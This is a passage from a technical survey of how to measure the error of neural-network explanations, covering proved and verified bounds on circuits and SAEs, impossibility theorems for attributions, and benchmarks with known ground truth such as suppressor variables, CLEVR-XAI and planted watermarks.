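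On IOI, the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary EAP-IG circuit and the same perfect accuracy. On photographs chosen to be difficult, the certified circuits identified the right class 94% of the time, compared with 7% for the full network. The circuits and the network must therefore have disagreed on at least 87% of the images, which is a bad sign for the circuits as explanations of the network, although Anani and colleagues present the result as better generalisation.

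Inclusion frequencies also don't show which edges occur together. In the OR example, half the searches might keep A and the other half B, so each would have a frequency of 0.5. Parekh's core would contain neither, and Anani and colleagues' method would abstain on both, although the behaviour needs one of them. Publishing the individual circuits along with the frequencies would let readers see that A and B are alternatives.

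## Proved bounds on explanation error

A proved bound gives an upper limit on an explanation's error for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody tried. Resampling can't rule out a large error on an untried prompt, because it only shows how much a circuit varies across prompts like those already collected. The proved limit is usually much larger than the true error.

### From tests to a bound

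Suppose a network and its explanation each take one number between 0 and 1, and an analyst compares their outputs at 11 evenly spaced inputs from 0 to 1. The largest difference is 0.03, but the worst-case error could be much larger if the difference spikes between two test points. Suppose the analyst also works out from the weights that the difference never changes faster than 2 units per unit of input. Every input lies within 0.05 of a test point, so the difference is at most 0.03 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.13 everywhere.

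If the true maximum is 0.03, the bound is more than four times too high. A finer grid would tighten it, but the number of test points grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. The same spacing in ten dimensions takes 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, test points. A proof about a larger network therefore needs another way to cover many inputs at once, and an explanation of how the network works can provide one.

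### Proofs built from an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to test every one. The models' average accuracy was 0.9992.

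Each network's head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.236 on average. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is 1 smaller.

A proof of accuracy has two parts. A general argument shows that a certain calculation, applied to any weights, never returns more than the network's true accuracy. A record of that calculation on one network's weights then gives the bound for that network. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. These are four of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried:

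| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Subcubic, with regrouping | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Subcubic, without regrouping | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

The cubic proof checks only simplified sequences. For the input 50, 20, 30, 40, these keep the largest number and the last one and contain only one other value, as in 50, 20, 20, 40 or 50, 30, 30, 40. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this design is right on the original sequence if it is right on all the simplified ones. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

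The subcubic proofs save more work by finding the worst case of each part of the network separately. This can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose a score is f + g, where f = 5 and g = −4 if y is 0, and f = −5 and g = 6 if y is 1. The score is always 1, but the separate minimums, −5 and −4, add up to −9. Regrouping moves the part of g that depends on y into f before taking the minimums, which then add up to 1. Gross and colleagues knew where to regroup because they had found which parts of the network barely depend on which inputs.

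More accurate explanations also tended to give tighter bounds. Many of the short proofs assume that attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same type and length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks where this assumption was closer to true.

### Comparing rival explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to compare explanations. Its main networks take two permutations of five objects and output the result of combining them. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways, and Wu and colleagues proposed an explanation that partly unifies those explanations.

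The checking program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how much higher the right answer scores than the others in that network. It then bounds how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones, and counts an input as correct only if a difference that large couldn't change which answer scores highest. The resulting bound is therefore valid even if the explanation is false, though it may be weak.

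With the new explanation, the check ran three times as fast as trying every input and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. The 95% bound is good evidence for the new explanation in those 45% of networks, but a weak bound is poor evidence against an explanation because the mathematics may be too crude to prove a stronger one.

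An explanation can also be exact without shortening the proof. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), an earlier analysis of networks that add numbers on a clock face described the MLP layer by listing its output for every input. The newer paper explains the layer as approximating an integral by a sum, so the error can be bounded without such a list.

### How small residues add up

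No explanation of these networks accounts for every weight, and what remains looks like noise. Under the GUM's rule for independent uncertainties, 100 unexplained terms of size 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, because many of them cancel. A proved bound has to hold even if none of them cancel, so it must allow for a total of 1. With 10,000 terms, the typical total is 1 and the worst case is 100.

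Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices together. A simple approximation of the product had a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise fails to build up in a network. One remedy they suggest is reasoning about typical cases instead of worst cases, but this would not give a guarantee.

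More layers make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error after layer l, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input and $\eta_l$ is the new error at that layer. If every layer adds 0.01 and magnifies nothing, the limit after ten layers is 0.1. If every layer can triple a difference, it is about 295, even if the network seldom magnifies real errors that much.

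For a language model with 33 million weights, the method gave a useful bound for a single MLP layer but none for the whole network. Part of the error comes from interactions between features, because the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron. That feature supplied about 30% of the total feature strength at a typical neuron. Adding a training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, so future crosscoders may be easier to use in proofs.

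### Circuits with guarantees

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to find circuits. They require a circuit C to satisfy

$$\|f_C(z) - f(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of a chosen input}$$

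where the components outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier then limits the difference between the two outputs.

Tight bounds on explanation error can be difficult to prove. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, while its explanation computes x directly. For x between −1 and 1, each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1. Using these ranges alone, a verifier can prove only that the network and the explanation differ by at most 2. Splitting the range of x at zero makes both ReLUs linear in each half, and algebra then shows that the difference is exactly 0. But each further ReLU can double the number of pieces, so 30 of them can produce over a billion. Verifiers therefore often compute looser bounds, which are sometimes too loose to prove a true claim.

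Hadad and colleagues started with the full network and removed components one at a time as long as the condition still held. They compared this search with a version that checks the condition only on sampled inputs. The verified circuits all met the tolerance throughout the region. The table shows how often the circuits found by sampling did, and the average computation verification required.

| Images | Sampled circuits that met the tolerance everywhere | Seconds per circuit, sampled → verified | Components, sampled → verified |
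|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 → 2,971 | 16.5 → 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 → 612 | 12.6 → 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 → 991 | 28.9 → 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 → 180 | 5.8 → 6.8 |

The verified circuits needed only about one to three more components (neurons for the digits, image filters elsewhere). The main drawback is computing time, which was up to about 50 minutes for a circuit with fewer than 20 components. The networks are small ones from verification research, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only slight changes to the chosen images.

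A second kind of guarantee addresses the choice of ablation. It keeps the input fixed and requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance for every set of values that components outside the circuit could take when the network runs on inputs in a region. For digits, only 58% of circuits found with zero ablation and 56% of those found with average values met this requirement.

Even a verified circuit may contain unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x. Removing any one term changes the output for positive x, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps all three, even though x alone gives the same output. They prove that the search leaves no unnecessary parts if adding components to a valid circuit can never make it invalid, and they identify conditions that ensure this. Non-identifiability remains a problem even under these conditions.

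### Verified bounds in language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to SAEs and transcoders for language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They wanted to bound the error for every version of a sentence made by replacing some words with synonyms. The verifier couldn't track all these versions through the whole network, so they ran a sample, drew a region around the resulting activations at each layer, and bounded the error everywhere in that region. This method doesn't prove that the activations for every version fall inside the region.

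At layer 1 of GPT-2, the SAE's error in any single entry of the activations was provably below 1. Changing the words could alter the activations by about the same amount. The bounds grew in later layers. The errors that Ladner and Althoff found by searching for inputs that produced large errors also grew, so the verifier's weakness does not fully explain the larger bounds.

Retraining the layer 6 SAE to reduce the verified error cut the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the network itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of single-synonym replacements. The region at layer 6 would have to be about five times as large to link the layers into a guarantee for the whole network.

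Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, bound a language model's expected loss rather than a worst-case error. They use held-out data to measure the loss with an SAE inserted, how much the SAE changes the loss, and how far new inputs depart from the features seen during calibration.

### Explanations simpler than the network

Some theorems limit how accurate an explanation can be. Rao measures the complexity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f. Rao proves that an explanation g with clearly smaller complexity than f must differ from f on at least one input. If g matched f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

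The theorem is correct but rules out very little. It concerns the length of the shortest program, not the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights that correctly tells even numbers from odd ones has a perfect one-line explanation. The theorem also guarantees only that a shorter explanation is wrong on at least one input. Suppose a network correctly classifies every 1,000-digit binary number as even or odd, except for one arbitrary number. A program for this network generally needs about 1,000 bits to specify the exception. The rule "even or odd" is much shorter and is wrong only on that input, so its worst-case error is 1 and its average error is practically zero. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, also cannot be computed in general, so nobody can use the theorem to find the smallest possible error for a particular network.

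Rao's stronger result concerns random functions that assign yes or no to each of N = 2ⁿ inputs. It states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of N outputs is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false as stated, because an explanation that stores 60% of the outputs and gives "no" for the rest is wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. Even then, the result is about random functions, and trained networks are far from random.

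Rao shows that a table of values on a fine enough grid can approximate any function whose slope has a fixed limit to within any given tolerance. With a slope of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the grid needs 64 cells for two inputs and about a trillion for ten, though a particular function may have a much shorter description. Rao also gives a minimum error for every such function, which can't be right because a constant function has a short and perfect explanation. Such a minimum can hold only for the hardest functions in the class.

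### Checking explanations from outside

People who receive an explanation may have to check it without access to the network. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who sees a random sample of cases, with the decision and the explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the network's decisions there. The auditor wants to estimate what share of explanations are wrong too often within their regions.

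The difficulty of auditing explanations depends on the locality λ, the smallest probability that a random case falls inside an explanation's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ. With much less data, any auditor will be wrong at least a third of the time for some combination of network and explanations. If a region contains one applicant in a million, the auditor needs about a million applicants to expect one in that region.

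Small regions may be unavoidable when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. For any linear rule applied within a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of all cases. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion. Shrinking the region to a single point would remove the error but make the explanation worthless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) likewise notes that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and convey nothing.

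The result depends heavily on the auditor's lack of access. An auditor who can choose inputs and generate realistic ones inside the region needs about 400 of them to estimate the error rate there to within five percentage points, however small the region is. The theorems don't cover SHAP, which doesn't specify a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a trustworthy audit needs a third party with more access to the model.

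### What attributions can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies the common use of attributions to predict what happens if a feature changes. Its theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

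Three functions of one feature show the problem. Let the input be 3 and the baseline 0.

| Function | Attribution at x = 3 | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 2) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| x − 3 ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Completeness requires each attribution to equal the change in output from the baseline. The first two functions therefore get the same attribution, although a small increase in x raises one and lowers the other. The third gets zero, although it is the most sensitive to x near 3. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

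The theorem concerns hypothesis tests that decide between two kinds of model behaviour, such as rising and falling. A test's score for each kind is its lowest chance of being right on any model with that behaviour. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "rising" with probability p has scores of p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem shows that no test based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total.

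This result requires a class of models that can behave one way near the input and another way farther away, as neural networks can. The baseline must also put some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest. With a baseline of 2.9, the first two functions would get attributions of 0.1 and −0.1, so they could be told apart. Linear models are an exception, and for very small changes the gradient gives the right answer.

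An attribution of 3 is exactly right as a comparison with the baseline, so the theorem does not show that the attributions are miscalculated, and a more precise calculation would not make them better at predicting the effect of a small change. A worst-case result does not prove that attributions usually mislead, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for random polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets. Their remedy is to change the feature and run the model again, which takes one extra run in the example.

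*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a limit on ranking correlated features. If two features always have the same value, one model may use only the first and an equally accurate model only the second. No single ranking can then put one feature above the other and match both models. This is a serious problem for learning about the data, but less so for explaining a single fixed network.

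### When a loose bound is worth more

A loose bound is most valuable when an opponent can choose the inputs. Suppose a company monitors a network through an explanation and can tolerate an error of 0.5. Tests on random inputs precisely estimate the average error at 0.02. A proved limit of 0.3 is fifteen times as large, but it guarantees that the error is tolerable on every input. The average can't rule out a rare input where the error is 0.9, which an attacker would search for. A proved limit of 0.6 wouldn't help, even if the true error never exceeded 0.02, because it would still allow errors above the company's tolerance.

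Bounds are also valuable when errors are rare but very harmful. If 10,000 random tests reveal no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that handles a billion inputs a day would fail 300,000 times a day.

An estimate is better than a proved bound for questions about ordinary use. Testing 10,000 random sequences would give the accuracy of a typical largest-of-four network to within about 0.0006, without any understanding of its mechanism, whereas the cubic proof guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0.953. The proof does, however, identify particular sequences on which the network is certain to be right. A bound is also useful only for inputs inside the region it covers, so the error of the verified image circuits on new photographs still has to be estimated.

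## Testing feature attributions where the right answer is known

To measure the error of attributions, researchers build datasets or models for which they know the correct attribution, then score explanation methods by how closely they recover it. They first have to decide whether the correct attribution should reflect how the labels depend on the features or how the network uses the features, because these can differ even when the network predicts perfectly.

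### Suppressor variables

Suppose a network has to predict a target z, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, from two inputs. The first is z + d, the target plus noise, and the second is d, the noise alone. If d is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model can predict z correctly at most 84% of the time from the first input alone, and 50% of the time from the second alone. The best model subtracts the second input from the first and is always right, because (z + d) − d = z.

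The second input is a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the target, but the model needs it to remove noise from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model still needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual.

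Now take a case where z is 1 and d is −1. The inputs are 0 and −1, and the model's output is 1. These are the attributions for that output:

| Method | First input (z + d) | Second input (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two methods give all the credit to an input unrelated to the target. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the attribution is for.

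### Data truth and model truth

Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, because most uses of attributions assume one. A scientist who sees that age is important may look for a link between age and the disease. A doctor who knows that no such link exists may reject a good model. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex may conclude that the model discriminates, although it may be using that input to cancel out an irrelevant sex difference in another input.

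People who want to explain the model itself would call the same attribution correct. Only the second input differs from the baseline of zero, so it accounts for the whole output. Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear here even what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Changing d in the real world would change both inputs by the same amount and leave the output the same. The output changes only if somebody edits the second input and leaves the first alone.

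Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. An applicant refused a loan, for example, wants to know about the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict which borrowers would default, then replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal Shapley values than with conditional ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is replaced with its average.

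A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the data rather than the model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional Shapley values found more of the 40. The type of model used tends to pick only a few genes from each correlated group, but conditional values share the credit with the other genes in the group.

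But conditional values don't solve the suppressor problem, as the table shows. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived the attributions of many popular methods for a more general version of the example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, both kinds of SHAP and several others gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Ignoring all but the top-ranked features would not help, because the suppressor's weight in the best model can be more than twice that of the informative input.

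A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the simple example, the covariance is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. The methods that succeeded all use the correlations in the training data, which can't be recovered from the model's weights.

The network does depend on a suppressor, so crediting one is not an approximation error. But it seriously misleads a reader who takes the attribution as a fact about the world. A benchmark that takes its right answers from the data therefore measures the error of the explanation method together with the difference between what the network computes and what is true of the data.

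### Removing features and retraining

Some tests, such as ROAR (Remove and Retrain), need no known answer. Researchers take the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, replace them with an average color, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The more the accuracy falls, compared with removing random pixels, the better they judge the explanation to be. In simpler removal tests without retraining, the original network may fail only because the altered images are unlike its training data.

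However, the accuracy then belongs to a different network from the one the explanation describes, as Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Suppose two inputs are always equal and the original network uses only the first. A correct explanation of that network gives the first input all the credit. But when researchers remove that input and train a new network, it learns to use the second input and the accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct explanation looks no better than a random one.

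ROAR does not measure data truth either. In the suppressor example, removing the second input lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to 84%, so a method would score better on ROAR for marking that input as important. Haufe and colleagues make this objection to removal tests in general. The positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. If an explanation blanks out the ears of every cat and the tail of every dog, the new network can tell the animals apart by where the blank patches are.

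### Models with known contributions

The most direct test of model truth uses a model whose contributions can be calculated. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built models that are sums of separate functions, so the value of each function is its exact contribution. For example, if the model is 2x₁ + x₂x₃, then at the point (1, 2, 3) the first feature contributes 2 and the other two jointly contribute 6.

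LIME and SHAP give each feature its own score, so Carmichael and Scheirer add up the scores of features that interact before comparing them with the right answer. In this example, scores of 2, 4 and 2 would be perfect, and so would 2, 3 and 3. This avoids disputes about how to divide the credit for an interaction. Carmichael and Scheirer also convert the scores to a common definition. For example, SHAP measures contributions relative to the average output, so they add the average contribution back.

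They measured error with both Euclidean and cosine distance. Euclidean distance is the ordinary distance between the two lists of contributions. Cosine distance is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it doesn't depend on the contributions' overall size.

Across 2,000 synthetic models made from random formulas, every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features rose, but only because it failed to produce explanations for many of the harder models. Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models and neural networks with the same additive structure on real data. These are some of the average cosine distances:

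| Data and model | SHAP | LIME | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, additive model | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.340 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| Credit risk, additive model | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.795 |
| Credit risk, neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.660 |

SHAP does well partly because of how the test is constructed. For a sum of functions, the marginal Shapley values of the features in each function add up to that function's contribution minus its average, so exact Shapley values would score perfectly after the conversion. SHAP's remaining errors must come from estimating the values, and more computing should reduce them. LIME's errors probably include a large modelling error.

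The definition of the right answer also affected another result. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR, which estimates conditional Shapley values, did worse than plain SHAP. SHAPR's distances ranged from 0.111 to 0.209 where they could test it. Conditional values credit features that are merely correlated with those the model uses. That was an advantage in the search for genes, but it is an error when the standard is the model.

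An explanation's contributions also add up to a prediction, but the accuracy of that prediction, called fidelity, was an unreliable sign that the contributions were right. Across the seven real-data models, the rank correlation between fidelity and the quality of the contributions ranged from 0.2 to 1.

### Pictures with marked evidence

Few image classifiers are sums of simple functions, so researchers instead mark the part of the image that contains the evidence. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated pictures of three to ten objects on a plain grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that draws the picture records which pixels belong to each object. For the 39,761 simple questions, the evidence is the set of pixels in the one object the question asks about. Another 100,000 questions involve counting or comparing objects. The evidence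 for these can be marked in more than one way, so each question has several alternative sets of pixels.

The benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the marked pixels. Rank accuracy is the share of the K pixels with the highest attributions that are marked, where K is the number of marked pixels. Suppose an image has four pixels with attributions of 6, 1, 2 and 1, and the first two are marked. The mass accuracy is 7/10. The two highest attributions are 6 and 2, and only the 6 is on a marked pixel, so the rank accuracy is 1/2.

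The network they explained answered 98% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives the average mass accuracy on its correct answers, first for all and then only for those where the object covered more than 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels.

| Method | All objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
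| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

Two other methods, Grad-CAM and Deconvnet, did much worse. The ranking depends on object size. The plain gradient did far worse than integrated gradients overall but slightly better on large objects.

These scores are probably better than an ordinary user would get, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its results with the known answers. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black one. Pixels that match the baseline receive no attribution, so a grey baseline almost removes the grey background from the attribution, whatever the network does. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. Samek also co-invented LRP, so an independent comparison would be useful.

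The benchmark assumes the network uses the marked object. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about color, which nobody can answer without looking at the object. The three best methods scored at most 0.02 higher on these questions, which suggests the assumption is reasonable for the other questions too. But the network compares pairs of positions in the image, so it may also use other objects to find the right one. Some of the attribution counted as error could then correctly describe the network.

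### Planted patterns with suppressors

The plain background in CLEVR-XAI contains no suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) adds them on purpose. Each image is 64 pixels square and contains Tetris shapes on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. In a harder task, the shapes can appear anywhere and in any rotation. In an XOR task, both shapes are always present, and the image belongs to one class if both are brighter or both are darker than the background, and to the other class if one is brighter and one is darker.

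The right answer is the set of pixels in the shapes. Clark and colleagues created suppressors by blurring the background noise, which correlated neighbouring pixels. A background pixel next to a shape contains no information about the class, but a network can use it to estimate the noise under the shape and subtract it.

One of their scores is the same as mass accuracy. Another is based on the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the attribution onto the right pixels. They divide the average distance moved by the largest distance in the image, about 89 pixels, and subtract the result from 1. Poor explanations can get high scores this way. An explanation with the right shape but shifted 9 pixels from its true position, more than the width of a block, would score 0.90.

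They tested sixteen methods on three kinds of network. Blurring the background lowered the scores in most cases, as they had predicted. No method was best overall, and networks with similar accuracy could have very different explanations. When the background was blurred, a Laplace filter beat nearly every method on the moving shapes and the XOR task, although it marks edges in the image and does not use the network.

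That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because an edge filter is well suited to finding a sharp shape on a blurred background. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) repeated the comparison on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edges are less clear, and the filters lost their advantage.

The same paper introduces PatternLocal, which extends the Pattern method to nonlinear networks. It fits a local surrogate such as LIME, then scores each feature by its covariance with the surrogate's output among nearby training examples. PatternLocal did much better than other attribution methods on the moving shapes and the XOR task, although edge filters matched or beat it on moving shapes with a blurred background. As in CLEVR-XAI, the researchers tuned every method using the known answers.

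Gjølbye and colleagues also prove that PatternLocal assigns exactly zero to a suppressor in a three-input example. The proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it holds only if the neighbourhood is wide. In the two-input example, suppose z also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the weight of a training example falls off as a bell curve of width τ around the input. The suppressor's score is then −1/(τ² + 1) times the score of the informative input. That factor is −0.1 at τ = 3 but −0.5 at τ = 1. In a very narrow neighbourhood, PatternLocal returns the surrogate's weights. A user therefore has to choose between suppressing the noise and describing the network close to one input.

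Comparisons like these go out of date as new methods appear. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype website where researchers submit the code of an explanation method and receive automatic scores and a place on a leaderboard. The site started with the Tetris images. Planned additions include the brain scans and a linear problem whose suppressor is specified exactly, so that the amount of suppression is known too.

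### Watermarks

In a well-known success for attributions, Lapuschkin and others discovered in 2019 that an image classifier relied on a photographer's watermark, which LRP had highlighted. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such highlighting depends on what a network has learned.

They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark contained no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of accuracy (the probability of ranking a random dog image above a random cat image) was 0.92 on images watermarked in the same proportions, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and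 dogs.

Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to test images and applied five attribution methods, including LRP and integrated gradients. They divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio for every kind of network. Whether the watermark had been a clue to the class during training explained at most 3%. The attributions also resembled the output of an edge filter.

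The networks trained without watermarks are not a perfect control. Their accuracy score fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 when most dogs and few cats had a watermark, so the watermark affected their outputs, and a correct explanation should assign it some importance. The researchers also took absolute values of the attributions, which removed information about whether the watermark pushed the output towards "dog". That information might have distinguished the networks that relied on the watermark. Even so, a highlighted watermark in an ordinary saliency map is weak evidence that a network has learned to depend on it.

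### Agreement between benchmarks

The rankings of methods from different tests do not agree well. LRP clearly did best on CLEVR-XAI, but no method was consistently best on the Tetris images, and LRP highlighted watermarks almost regardless of the network's training. SHAP was nearly perfect on additive models but gives credit to suppressor variables. PatternNet, an earlier extension of the Pattern method, did well when the Tetris shapes stayed in one place and badly when they moved. LIME is a partial exception, since it did poorly on both additive models and many of the Tetris images.

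Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the benchmarks define the right answer differently. Much of the rest comes from differences in settings. The change of baseline on CLEVR-XAI lowered the mass accuracy of integrated gradients by 0.44, three times the gap between that method and LRP. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide for a user whose data, network or settings differ much from those in the test.

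### Uncertainty sets for the true explanation

The choice of model is a further source of error for people who want to learn about the data. When two inputs are always equal, equally accurate models can rely on either one, so an exact attribution might give the first input a score of 1 for one model and 0 for another.

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) therefore report a range of importance for each feature. They find the smallest and largest importance that the feature has in any model of a chosen type whose loss is close to the lowest achievable (the Rashomon set). For the two equal inputs, each range is 0 to 1. They can measure loss only on a finite sample, so they loosen the loss cutoff slightly to ensure that the range covers the feature's importance in the best model with a stated probability.

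*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) combines this idea with resampling of the data, because the set of good models can change from sample to sample. In experiments, its method was more accurate than earlier ones at recovering how important each variable was in the process that generated the data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the coverage guarantees to cases where the dataset lacks a variable that affects the outcome.

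For explanations such as LIME and Shapley values, *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2022) constructs a set that contains the explanation of the unknown true model with high probability, even for a finite sample. A later version (2023) gives both a frequentist and a Bayesian method, and defines the target as the explanation of the best possible model.

*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives a distribution over explanations from a probability distribution over a network's weights. Its error bound has two terms, the sampling error from drawing a finite number of networks and the bias from using an approximate distribution over weights. Measuring this bias directly would require a suitable reference distribution of explanations.

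A narrow uncertainty set can still mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. With enough data from the suppressor example, the set of good linear models shrinks to the one that subtracts d. An uncertainty set for that model's gradient would then exclude zero for the second input, even though that input has no relation to the target.

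## Testing explanations on networks whose mechanism is known

A dataset with a known answer can show whether an attribution picks out the right inputs, but not whether a circuit describes the right internal steps. Checking the steps requires a network whose steps are already known. Circuits worked out by hand are a poor substitute. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found in *INTERPBENCH* that some components outside the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small affect the answer more than some inside it. Researchers therefore choose a mechanism first and build a network that implements it, much as engineers test a program on a problem constructed to have a known solution.

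### Compiling a program into a transformer

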